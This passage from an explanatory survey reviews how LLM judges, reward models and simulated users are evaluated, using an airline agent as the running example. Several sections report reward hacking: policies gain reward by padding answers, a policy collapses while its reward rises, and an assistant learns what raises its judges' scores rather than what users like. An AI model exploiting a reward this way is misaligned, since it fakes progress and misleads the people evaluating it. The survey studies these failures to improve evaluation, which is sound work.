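Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured three biases that researchers still check for. To test for position bias, they showed each judge two similar answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. If the airline always showed its new agent's answer second, a judge that favours the first answer would make the new agent look worse than it is.

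To test for length bias, the researchers took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made them longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answers 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 9% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct this bias, because the padded answer is longer in either position.

Length is a poor guide to correctness. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that prefers the longer of two answers. It picked the correct answer 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time in coding, both below the 50% expected by chance. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences.) A policy can also pick up a length bias from its reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025),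 a policy trained on a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised its scores by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

The evidence that judge models favour their own answers was weaker. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. All these figures describe judges from 2023, so an airline that uses a newer judge should repeat the tests.

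### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and give right answers such as red and green similar scores.

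Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The best in Malik and colleagues' comparison averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most of the labels come from checks of correctness or compliance rather than from people's votes, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model can predict what people will prefer.

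Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4o predicted 67.7% of the individual votes correctly. But because errors on individual votes largely cancel when averaged over thousands of votes, a ranking of the 20 models based on GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking based on people's votes.

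Newer models are not much better than older ones at predicting the votes. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Align* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% on a two-answer version of RewardBench 2, but 62.7% on the Chatbot Arena votes. The best model they tested on the votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 69.8%. Each pair of answers has only one vote, so the data don't show how often people agree with each other, or therefore how much higher a model could score.

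### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

An airline that wants to train its agent on a reward model would like to choose the reward model by its benchmark score, because training an agent with each candidate is expensive. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the trained model's quality, while Wen and colleagues found accuracy insufficient. The table adds Malik and colleagues' results. DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores new answers from the policy throughout training.

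| | Frick and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 9 existing ones | 10 trained with different amounts of label noise | 113 for best-of-16, 17 for PPO |
| Measure of success | 12,190 human votes | Score from another reward model | Scores on standard tasks |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.77 (DPO) | 0.75 (best-of-n), 0.64 (PPO) | 0.87 (best-of-16), little among decent reward models (PPO) |

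The first two studies found almost the same correlation and differ mainly in how they describe it. Accuracy may be the best predictor available, but a correlation of 0.77 accounts for only about 59% of the variation between trained policies.

Frick and colleagues' study is the only one of the three that measured success by asking people. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model's top selections to train a separate copy of the same language model. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena. Based on their ratings, the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four scored slightly below the language model without this training, though within the margin of error.

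With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained models also came from the same website, so the study supports choosing a reward model by how accurately it predicts the preferences of the people who will judge the final system. It gives less reason to trust a general benchmark, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final votes. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots also predicted almost nothing about the policy it trained, although an airline needs that ability to compare finished agents.

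Wen and colleagues had more control over the reward models, because they trained all ten from the same starting model and changed only the share of flipped labels. They then used each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. This design isolates the effect of label noise, but real reward models also differ in training data and architecture, and the study involved no human raters. Accuracy was a weaker predictor under PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, than under best-of-n, which changes the policy less. Accuracy became a better predictor when they tested the reward models on more answers per prompt.

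Malik and colleagues' results suggest why accuracy may stop being useful during training. Under PPO, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. But when the reward model and the policy had different starting models, performance dropped sharply, even with reward models that scored very well on the benchmark.

Lai and colleagues found that LLM judges with similar benchmark accuracy can have very different effects when used for training. They trained Qwen3-8B separately with two judges that scored 88.5% and 87.9% on their version of RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the first judge collapsed on other tests, while the one trained with the second improved. They attribute this to correct choices made for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. By their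 count, this applied to 37% of the first judge's correct choices and 20% of the second's.

The second judge, Qwen3-14B, belongs to the same model family as the policy, so Malik and colleagues' finding about starting models might also explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model tested, at 1.7%, but it also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its rate may be low partly because it favored its own reasons.

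Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but a reward model that overrates a false refund promise does more harm than one that wrongly ranks two replies the agent never gives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do in training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. An airline can use accuracy to rule out poor reward models, but choosing among the good ones requires short training runs whose results people check.

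### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An airline that only wants to know a finished agent's pass rate can correct for the judge's errors. Let θ be the true pass rate, TPR the judge's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. The judge passes a share

$$q = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

of conversations. With θ = 0.60, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.62. The airline sees only the 0.62, but if it has estimated the two error rates from a sample that people graded, it can solve for the true rate:

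$$\theta = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.62 - 0.2}{0.7} = 0.60$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a classical formula for imperfect tests. It gives wrong results if the error rates change. For example, a new agent might write replies that are more convincing but no more reliable, raising the judge's false-positive rate to 0.3. The table shows what happens if the airline keeps using the old rates.

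| | Old agent | New agent, equally good | New agent, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Pass rate after correction with old rates | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The correction removes almost none of the new error, and the worse agent appears slightly better than the old one. A small human sample might not reveal the change. If 40 of 100 graded conversations are failures, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 could plausibly be due to chance.

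Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two rates separately. The airline has people grade a random sample of the new agent's conversations, calculates how much the judge's pass rate on that sample differs from theirs, and subtracts the difference from the judge's pass rate on all conversations. If people pass 60 of 100 conversations and the judge passes 66 of the same 100, the airline subtracts 0.06. The corrected rate is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, but the airline needs new human labels for every new agent.

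### How many human labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited free judge labels, the number of human labels needed for a given precision can fall only to a share $1-\rho^2$ of the original number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For binary verdicts,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}{q(1-q)}$$

For the judge that agreed with the person on 86% of conversations, this is 0.24 × 0.49 / 0.2356 = 0.50. The airline therefore needs about 500 human labels instead of 1,000. To need only 200, it would have to use a judge that correctly labeled 95% of the good conversations and 95% of the bad ones.

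*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge helps most if all its errors are rejections of correct answers. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and the number of human labels needed falls from 1,000 to 556. This limit matters most for the newest models, because a more accurate judge may not exist. It needn't apply to the airline if its judge can look up the booking database and the refund rules, since checking an answer against them may be easier than producing it.

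In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from a small human sample by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, but restrict each error rate to a range that the human labels make plausible. For example, if people fail 40 conversations and the judge passes 8 of those, the range for the false-positive rate is about 0.14 to 0.29. The restriction can bias the estimate slightly, but it prevents a few unusual labels from pushing the error rates to implausible values.

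In experiments, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that estimates separate error rates for cases where the judge is more or less confident had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. Mean squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to having 43% more human labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

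The method still needs human labels for the agent under test. If the airline reused the range of false-positive rates from its old agent, that range would not include the new agent's rate of 0.3, and the estimated pass rate would again be too high.

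## Comparing simulated users with real users

Researchers can test an LLM judge by having people grade the same finished conversations. A simulated user is harder to test because each of its messages changes what the agent does next. If a simulated customer volunteers her booking number, the agent never has to ask for it, and the rest of the conversation changes too. Researchers therefore give people and simulators the same tasks and agent, then compare the conversations, outcomes and ratings.

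Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Their 451 participants played the customers in three separate groups, each covering every task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, and people and models answered the same survey about it.

### An index of likeness to people

The researchers average six scores to get an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how much information users give at once, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react to problems. Each combines several measured features. If a feature averages $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

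$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, so politeness scores 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3) = 48. The fifth score is based on calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across several levels of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the survey answers match.

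The table compares the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the participants, whose scores come from comparing the three groups with one another.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
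| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the difference between the two totals. It includes features such as the use of dashes, which may have little effect on the agent. Without style, the difference would shrink from 16.7 points to 11.5, so the size of the difference depends a good deal on how the researchers weighted the parts.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below GPT-4o mini at 72.1. UserLM and three other models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

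The human benchmark also has a weakness, because a language model screened the participants' conversations and kept only those it classified as serious attempts. When the researchers checked the model on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a person had accepted. If it tended to reject terse or confused participants, the benchmark lost some of the behaviour that is hardest to simulate.

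### Cooperative customers and measured success

When people played the customers, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations, according to the benchmark's automatic reward. With most general-purpose simulators, its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this is because simulated customers are too cooperative.

In one example from the study, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for her details, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and she needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, while simulators tended to suggest politely that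 it try something else.

The four fine-tuned simulators produced success rates below 63.6%, but the researchers attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism. UserLM, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, which is a reason for caution about the lower coding and mathematics scores that Naous and colleagues obtained with UserLM.

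Part of the gap in success may come from how the human participants played their roles. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who had caused each failure. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 22 failures and the user alone for 18. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 11 and the user alone for 28.

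Real customers also misunderstand agents and leave things out, so an airline that studied only simulated failures would probably focus too much on the agent's use of tools and too little on its explanations. But the participants were working from written instructions. Someone acting out a keyboard exchange is more likely to forget that the new one should have clicky switches than a customer who wants them. Neither study can separate these mistakes from the difficulties that real customers would have.

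### Generous ratings and a strict program

Zhou, Sun and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail because its agreement with people was close to the average for simulators. It rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for human-likeness, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. But it judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did, so subtracting one fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct both errors.

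Participants were also no more likely to report success when the automatic reward was 1 than when it was 0. They rated 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

τ-bench's rewards and people's verdicts can differ partly because the program accepts only a particular final state of the database, while a customer may be happy with another solution. A correct refusal can also earn a reward of 1 even though the customer doesn't get what she wanted. People's verdicts are also imperfect, because a customer may happily accept a refund that breaks company rules. Other researchers have also found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards.

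The success rates of 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure how often the agent produced the result the benchmark expected, not how often it satisfied customers. They are still comparable because the program applied the same rule to both kinds of conversation.

### Different simulators and different customers

The measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated user. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed simulators between two tests of the same agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

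To compare simulated users with people, they chose 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person did four tasks. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They also recruited younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. With simulated users, the agent's success rate on these tasks was 50.0%.

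| Participants | Success with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference in success between these two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Since the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference. The differences between countries were not significant.

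The calibration errors are probably too high. The researchers used the same five simulated runs both to sort tasks by the agent's success and to calculate its simulated success rate. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would count the task as a 0% task. Even if the simulated users behaved exactly like the human ones, the agent would therefore complete some of these 0% tasks in new runs. Chance thus explains part of the agent's 30.8% success rate with US participants on tasks it had never completed with simulated users. The comparison between groups is more reliable because it uses the same simulated figures for everyone.

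Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by basing difficulty on all their simulators together. They also measured the calibration error between groups of people, which was 0.081. DeepSeek-V3.1's error of 0.119 looks much less alarming when compared with this human baseline instead of zero.

### Attempts to fix the simulator with a prompt

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a less polite and forthcoming simulated customer by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table gives the percentage of messages with each feature, except in the second row, which gives the share of all the user's words that came in the first two messages.

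| Feature | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Words in first two messages | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Change of approach | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Dashes | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and less forthcoming at the start, as intended, but it moved the other four features further from people's behaviour. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The test covered one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist. But an airline can't assume a prompt has made the simulator more realistic overall because it fixed the feature somebody complained about.

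Seshadri and colleagues got similarly mixed results. Limiting the simulator to one or two polite phrases per conversation reduced calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the equivalent change for Kenya increased it by 8.6. They re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels after each change, so some of these differences may also be due to chance.

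### When simulated ratings follow human ones

Simulators may work better with more detailed information about individual users than with general instructions. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the person in mathematics, and in the rest it helped them write a document such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose their own problem or topic, which makes their behaviour more natural than in τ-bench. They rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

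The researchers used GPT-4o to extract a profile of each user from the conversation. A profile could include what the user knew, what kind of document she wanted, how long her messages were and how she gave feedback. GPT-4o then played that user in a new conversation, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistant.

To compare the simulated and human ratings, the researchers divided the tutoring conversations into 27 groups by assistant and difficulty, and the writing conversations into 27 groups by assistant and type of document. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, while one with a person cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending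 on the task.

GPT-4o's ratings of the original human conversations had correlations with the participants' ratings of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. If the simulated users behaved exactly like the real ones, their conversations would be expected to give the same correlations. Replacing real users with simulated ones instead lowered the correlation by 0.06 for tutoring and 0.19 for writing, so the simulator was a much bigger problem for writing.

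These are good results, but three features of the study may make them look better than they are:

- The 27 groups come from only nine assistants. Even if all 27 were independent, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.85.
- Some of the assistants were easy to tell apart. In document writing, people gave all of them similar ratings except the two weak Phi-3 models.
- The profile comes from the conversation that the simulator is supposed to predict. If a poor assistant annoyed the user, her profile may describe her as critical, and the simulated user will then be critical of the same assistant.

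Dou and colleagues later used one fixed set of profiles to test 18 assistants, which avoids the last problem, but they had no human ratings to check most of the results against. In document writing, 17 of the 18 assistants received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, so the simulator could identify a very poor assistant but hardly separated the rest.

### Planting faults to test the tests

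A high fidelity score is useful only if a bad simulator would score lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues checked this by deliberately spoiling a simulator in ten ways. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and designs. For each fault, they generated a normal and a faulty conversation from the same opening message with the same agent. They grouped the faults by what each would mainly distort:

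| What the fault distorts | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Comparison of agents | Favouring one agent; holding a grudge that the real user formed against the original agent |
| Behaviour of users as a population | Approving broken work; stopping too early; stating all requirements at the start |
| Fidelity to the individual user | Pursuing a different goal; dropping requirements; using another writing style; helping to debug; switching language |

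They then applied four sets of measures, three adapted from earlier work and one they designed. A set detected a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty conversations reliably lower scores. The measures from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together (a test of coding agents) each detected six faults, and those from VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users) detected five. All three sets missed the favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

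The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults. This is weak evidence that the measures would detect faults designed by someone else, because the researchers designed both the faults and the measures around the same three levels. The margin was also sometimes small. Favouritism lowered their measure of ranking agreement by 0.04, which counted as a detection. It lowered SimulatorArena's measure by 0.03, but this didn't count because the uncertainty interval included zero.

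Detecting a fault on average across many conversations is also much easier than identifying which conversations are faulty. When the study's best measure of fidelity to individuals was set to let through 5% of the faulty conversations, it kept only 10% of the normal ones. Stopping conversations too early even raised some of the population scores, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people do and cutting it off made conversation length more realistic.

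The comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions used this suite and no planted faults. No simulator led on all three levels. The overall score in the table is the geometric mean of the other three scores.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individuals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
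| Researchers' own, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Researchers' own, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench's | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B (trained to simulate users) | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The researchers' own simulators scored best on population and individual fidelity. But they had an advantage on individual fidelity because their profiles list the user's goal, requirements and manner, which is what that score measures.

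SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the nine agents with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. The version with Sonnet 5 got 26 right. The researchers inferred the correct order from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the users' replies in those sessions as acceptance, correction, rejection and so on, and the researchers calculated a satisfaction score from the labels. The same model labelled the simulated replies. If it mistakes sarcasm for approval in both sets, for example, the two rankings will agree more closely than real and simulated satisfaction do.

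### Why realism and ranking come apart

A simulator can predict an agent's success rate without behaving much like a person. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between two groups of people, but scored only 60.3 on the overall index. Dou and colleagues found that imitating a user's writing style did little on its own to improve agreement with human ratings. For tutoring, the best profile described only the user's interaction style, such as how they sought clarification and gave feedback.

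Unrealistic behaviour changes a ranking only if it helps some agents more than others. Suppose the airline compares agent A, which is good at asking for missing details, with agent B, which uses the booking system better but often goes ahead without the details it needs. The invented figures show their success rates.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gives every detail at once | 0.80 | 0.90 |
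| Agent has to ask for details | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Real customers (30% give every detail) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| First simulator (60% do) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Second simulator (100% do) | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Customers in the first simulator volunteer details twice as often as real customers, which overstates both agents' success, but A still ranks first. The second simulator ranks B first, and choosing B would give the airline 11 fewer successful conversations in every 100. B ranks above A once more than two thirds of simulated customers give every detail, so a cooperative simulator is most likely to lead to the wrong choice when the agents differ in how well they deal with uncooperative people.

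Realistic messages can also produce a wrong ranking. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, while the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A customer might write either reply, but because both agents got the same approval, the simulated feedback doesn't show which one did the job.

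There is less evidence on whether simulated users rank agents correctly than on how realistic they are. Participants in both τ-bench studies talked to a single agent, so those studies show that simulated users give inaccurate success rates, but not whether they would rank agents wrongly. The two studies that compared rankings found moderate to good agreement, with language models doing some of the rating or labelling.

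A correct ranking is enough if the airline only has to choose between finished agents and has checked the simulator against real users on agents with similar strengths and weaknesses. The airline can't determine from the ranking whether the winner is good enough to launch, whether it works equally well for AAVE speakers, or which of its faults to fix first.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The airline would still need about 280 human conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of confirming A's lead of 0.11 at the 5% significance level.

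## Training with simulated people and testing with real ones

An airline that trains its agent on simulated customers needs to test it with something other than those simulated customers. The best test is to have real people use the agent or compare it with another agent. Some studies do this, while others rely on a different simulator, a language model applying a checklist, or records of people's past choices.

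### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues asked whether researchers could develop training methods on simulated preferences and then use them on human ones. They built 13 simulated annotators, each of which reads two answers to an instruction and picks one. The annotators differed in the language model, the prompt, the examples in the prompt and the number of answer pairs per request. For training data, the researchers also reversed a random 25% of the choices. A thousand simulated comparisons cost about $6, compared with about $300 for a thousand from crowd-workers.

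Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and another person agreed with it on 66%. A single GPT-4 prompt also reached 65%, so agreement alone doesn't justify the extra annotators or the reversals.

The researchers added the reversals because people are inconsistent. A single choice differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the simulated annotators with reversals, and 10% for GPT-4 with a single prompt.

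This inconsistency affected training. When policies learned from human comparisons, crowd-workers liked them more at first and then less as optimisation continued, so overoptimisation also occurs with human judges. The noisy annotators reproduced this rise and fall, mostly because of the random reversals. GPT-4 with a single prompt did not, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that much longer optimisation was safe.

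### The same ranking, but a worse policy

For their main test, Dubois and colleagues ran the training methods twice, once with simulated annotators comparing the training examples and judging the resulting policies, and once with humans doing both. Each policy's score was how often the judges preferred its answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Across ten systems, the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

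The researchers had not trained four of the ten systems, including GPT-4 and a basic LLaMA model, and systems that differ so much in quality are easy to rank. Without these four, the correlation was 0.94. Two of the remaining six had not learned from comparisons. Both procedures put the other four in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

A matching ranking doesn't show that the policies are equally good, because each method produced a different policy in each procedure. PPO came first among the trained methods in both, but the PPO policy that people liked had learned from people. Dubois and colleagues therefore also asked crowd-workers to judge policies trained on simulated comparisons:

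| Policy | Preferred to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO, human comparisons | 55% |
| PPO, GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Starting model, before PPO | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated annotators | 43% |

PPO raised the starting model's score from 37% to 47% with the simulated annotators, but people saw no improvement. An airline could have used the noisy annotators to choose PPO as its training method, but it would have gained nothing by launching the policy trained with them.

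The reversals probably explain part of this failure. With 25% of choices reversed, a model needs about four times as many labels to learn a weak preference equally well. Training on GPT-4's more consistent labels produced a better policy, but the results were misleading about how the methods behave with human data. Bernard and Balog's distinction between simulators for training and for evaluation applies here too.

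### Assistants that people tried

AlpacaFarm's annotators only compare finished answers, while a simulated user takes part in the conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to five turns, and the same two LLM judges scored the conversations for every copy. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages from WildChat.

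The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants. At each turn, participants saw two anonymous replies side by side, chose one and continued from it.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator or original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned or with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
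| Trained with role-playing simulator or original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the role-playing simulator produced no gain that people noticed, but it raised the LLM judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. The score also rose from 60.9 to 72.9 in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, which was not used to train this assistant. So a gain that carries over to an unfamiliar simulator may not carry over to people. The same LLM judges scored the assistant in training and in these tests, so it may have learned what raises their scores rather than what users like.

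The airline might gain less from a fine-tuned simulator than these results suggest, because participants only did writing tasks. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with checklists, and had three other language models check the responses against them. On creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more checklist items than the one trained with the role-playing simulator. The difference was not significant on mathematics and coding tasks, which have correct outcomes, as many airline requests do.

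A role-playing simulator can still train an assistant that people like better. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used GPT-4o-mini to play a user with a hidden goal. To score a candidate reply, they let the simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and averaged this reward:

$$R = \text{task success} + \text{engagement} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1)$$

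An LLM judge scores engagement from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for text the user has to read or write. Suppose the airline's agent can either book a flight at once or first ask whether price or arrival time matters more. Booking at once succeeds half the time, with an engagement score of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.2, for an average reward of 0.7. Asking first raises success to 80% and engagement to 0.7, with a penalty of 0.3, for an average reward of 1.2. A reward based only on the immediate reply might not reflect the value of the question.

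In the final test, 201 crowd-workers each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. With the trained model, 56.9% of participants rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the original. The gap is 17.6 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues give the same number as the increase in user satisfaction. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, which would give the gap a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 35 points. Participants using the trained model also spent 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one.

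Some participants complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. In a separate question-answering test, a version trained on coding tasks asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%. Training with a simulated user that answers any number of questions without complaint could lead the assistant to ask unnecessary ones, although the study didn't test that explanation.

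The two studies got different results with role-playing simulators, and they differ in too many ways to tell why. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, a different simulator and a reward that measured task success directly. They also didn't train a second assistant with a more realistic simulator, and people might have liked that assistant even more.

### Tests with other simulators, checklists and old choices

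In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator partly on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies. They also rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of difficult behaviour found in that data, such as hiding a requirement or refusing to clarify a request. They then trained one agent with this simulator as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user.

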